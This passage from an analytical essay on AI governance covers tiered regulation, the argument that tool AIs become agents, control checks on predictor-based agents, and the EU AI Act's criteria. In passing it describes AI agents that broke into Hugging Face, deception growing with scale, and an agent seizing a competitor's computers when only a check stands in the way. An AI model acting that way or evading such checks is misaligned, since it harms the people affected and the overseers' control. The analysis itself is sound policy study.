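| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
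| 3 | Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case with much stronger guarantees, including a permanent off-switch |
| 4 | Above a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a certain level. The limit for tier 4 is $10^{27}$ operations in training or $10^{20}$ per second in use, and it would stay in force until governments agreed to raise it. Aguirre also wants the developers of systems with all three properties to face the strictest legal liability.

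The scheme accounts for how the same model can become more dangerous when a company gives it more autonomy. It also covers some misuse, since a general, skilled chatbot would be in tier 2 and need a safety case even if it had no goals. But counting properties is a crude way to estimate harm. A specialised biology model might be strong only in intelligence and face the light rules of tier 1, although its one skill could contribute to a pandemic. A simple worm, strong only in autonomy, would be in the same tier.

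The tiers also apply to one system at a time. A company could connect a general adviser to a narrow autonomous agent and get all three properties from two systems in lower tiers. Regulators would have to assess the combination, as with Carlsmith's company. They would also have to decide what counts as "strong", and companies would have commercial reasons to argue that their products fell just short of that threshold.

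### Why agents may win anyway

Those commercial reasons are the first half of the best-known objection to any plan that withholds agency. Gwern Branwen makes this objection in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a "tool" is an AI that only gives information and leaves people to decide what to do with it. He argues that users want information only as a means to an end. People ask Google Maps for a good route, for example, because they want to be at their destination.

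People also slow AI down, so the better the AI gets, the more a company gains by letting it act alone. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to analyse a batch of loan applications and a person takes one hour to check the results. Making the AI 100 times faster cuts the job from 600 minutes to about 65. The person's check now takes up 92% of that time, and removing it would make the job another 12 times faster.

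Human checking may not help much by then. Branwen describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters used the computer to catch their own mistakes, but by around 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit. A person who approves hundreds of correct recommendations can also lose the skill to notice a wrong one.

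*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning of human extinction, likewise points out that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it. OpenAI researchers' heavy use of agents in 2026 fits this prediction well. *Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument that doesn't depend on commercial pressure. If a warehouse owner asks a very capable tool for the best way to run the warehouse, the correct answer may be to put the tool in charge, since it is the most effective resource the owner has.

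Branwen also argues that agency makes a system smarter, because agents can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. Suppose that an alloy fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the alloy fails at one temperature. A system that chooses the tests can start at 500, then try 250 or 750, halving the range each time. After 10 tests it knows the answer to within about one degree. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures would need roughly 2,000 tests to do as well.

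Branwen extends this to choices inside the network, such as which part of an input should get the most computation. He also offers a quick proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does and possibly more. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile.

The proof concerns performance and doesn't show that the gain is large. It also uses a very broad idea of action. A network that attends more to one word than another is making a choice in some sense, but this gives it no reason to resist being turned off. The examples give much better support to the claim that choosing helps with learning than to the claim that choosing requires the sort of agency involved in takeover.

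Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without training an agent by reinforcement learning. In the alloy example, a predictor could estimate the chance of failure at each temperature, and a short program could always test the temperature where that chance is closest to 50%. This gives the full benefit of halving the range, with no goals in the predictor and a simple, visible goal in the program. It is unknown whether the same method would work as well for choosing a research programme in cancer biology.

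Language models get most of their breadth from predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting, which suggests that a tool can become very knowledgeable. But developers have relied on reinforcement learning for many of the recent gains in coding and maths. Leaving it out would probably make models less capable, at least until Scientist AI or something similar shows that another method can match it.

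### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user may be able to add the agency that a developer left out. Scaffolds already do this for chatbots, and an honest predictor would suit one unusually well. The user's program would list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal, carry out the best one and repeat. Richens and colleagues' point that an accurate world model is enough in principle for planning applies here. According to the abstract of the 2026 safety case, its guarantees "do not preclude" using the Predictor in an agentic system.

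Proponents mainly reply that some agency is acceptable if people can see where it is. In such a system, the goal is in ordinary code that an engineer can read and change, whereas a goal that developed inside a neural network may be impossible to find. The Predictor can also block dangerous actions. Because this check is automatic, it avoids much of the delay of human approval, though it would still use some extra computing power for each action.

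A visible goal can still be a bad one. If the code tells the system to maximise a company's profits, the most effective plan might be to take control of a competitor's computers, and only the check would prevent it. Suppose the check misses one in every 1,000 harmful actions. If the company's agents propose 10,000 such actions, about ten get through. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. If a second check also missed one in 1,000 and the errors were fully independent, only one harmful action in a million would pass both.

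None of this works if the user controls the whole system, because anyone who steals the model or downloads a published copy can remove the check. A developer could keep the model on its own computers and refuse suspicious requests, but that is ordinary security, which the Predictor's design does not improve. Drexler accepts that dangerous agents may be easy to build whatever careful developers do, and proposes that these developers use bounded AI services to detect and contain such agents. This is probably also the best case for Scientist AI, which could be useful without replacing agents, as long as it can judge their actions more honestly than another agent would.

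### The claim that we can only "pick two"

A conjecture on AI safety forums generalizes these design choices into a law that an AI can be excellent at only two of generality, agency and alignment (doing what people intend). Under this conjecture, a general system can be aligned if it only answers questions, and an agent can be aligned if it is narrow, like a self-driving car, but a general agent can't be aligned.

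The conjecture is a useful description of what each proposal gives up, but there is very little evidence that it is a law. The support is mostly examples of existing systems that fit it, and includes no experiment that varies one property and measures the others. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable general agent reliably do what people intend, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face illustrate. But an unsolved problem is not evidence of a necessary trade-off. In 1900, nobody could build a heavy aircraft that flew well, but weight and flight were not incompatible. The conjecture's author also accepts that future methods might achieve all three.

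AI systems that lack either breadth or agency aren't reliably safe. A narrow recommender can still influence its users in ways nobody wanted, and a chatbot without tools may tell people what they want to hear. Leaving out one property removes some ways for a system to go wrong, but the developer still has to align the system.

Bengio and colleagues cite some more direct evidence for the conjecture. In experiments, current AI systems tended to become more prone to misalignment and deception when trained with more computing power. But more computing power usually increases capability, breadth and agentic skill together, so we can't tell which is responsible. Scientist AI's designers also expect their system to become safer with more computing power, because its training brings it closer to a single correct answer. If they are right, the trend comes from how developers train current models rather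 than from any general law.

### What the EU's criteria track

The European Union's AI Act doesn't ask developers to leave out any property, but it does have to decide which systems deserve the most attention. It starts with breadth. A "general-purpose AI model" is one that shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these models count as having "systemic risk", and their developers have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, which is a hundredth of Aguirre's limit. The European Commission can also designate other models, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

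| Criterion | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Size, a rough sign of capability |
| Quality or size of the training data | Size, and perhaps breadth |
| Computing power used in training | Size, a rough sign of capability |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Breadth, and capability within each type |
| Benchmarks and evaluations | Breadth (number of tasks), ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, and affordances (access to tools) |
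| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, or other signs of high market impact | Reach |
| Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The Act's criteria include autonomy and affordances, but only as parts of one criterion. No criterion covers whether a model pursues goals of its own, or how persistently it pursues the goals it is given. This may be sensible for a law, since a regulator can count users much more easily than it can establish a model's goals. But it means the Act wouldn't distinguish well between Scientist AI and an equally large model trained to act by itself for days.

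The criteria for reach have no equivalent in Aguirre's tiers. These criteria matter for self-fulfilling predictions and gradual disempowerment, where the danger depends on how many people and institutions rely on the same system. Reach is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because one user may be enough to cause harm.

This part of the Act covers only general-purpose models, so a powerful narrow system can fall outside it, although other parts of the law may apply. The reference to biological sequences suggests that the drafters were thinking about specialised science models, but such a model would still have to count as general-purpose. The argument over whether AlphaFold 3 is general therefore matters legally. A small general model in a very effective scaffold is another difficult case, because training it might take far fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission would then have to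 notice what the model could do with its tools and designate it on that basis.
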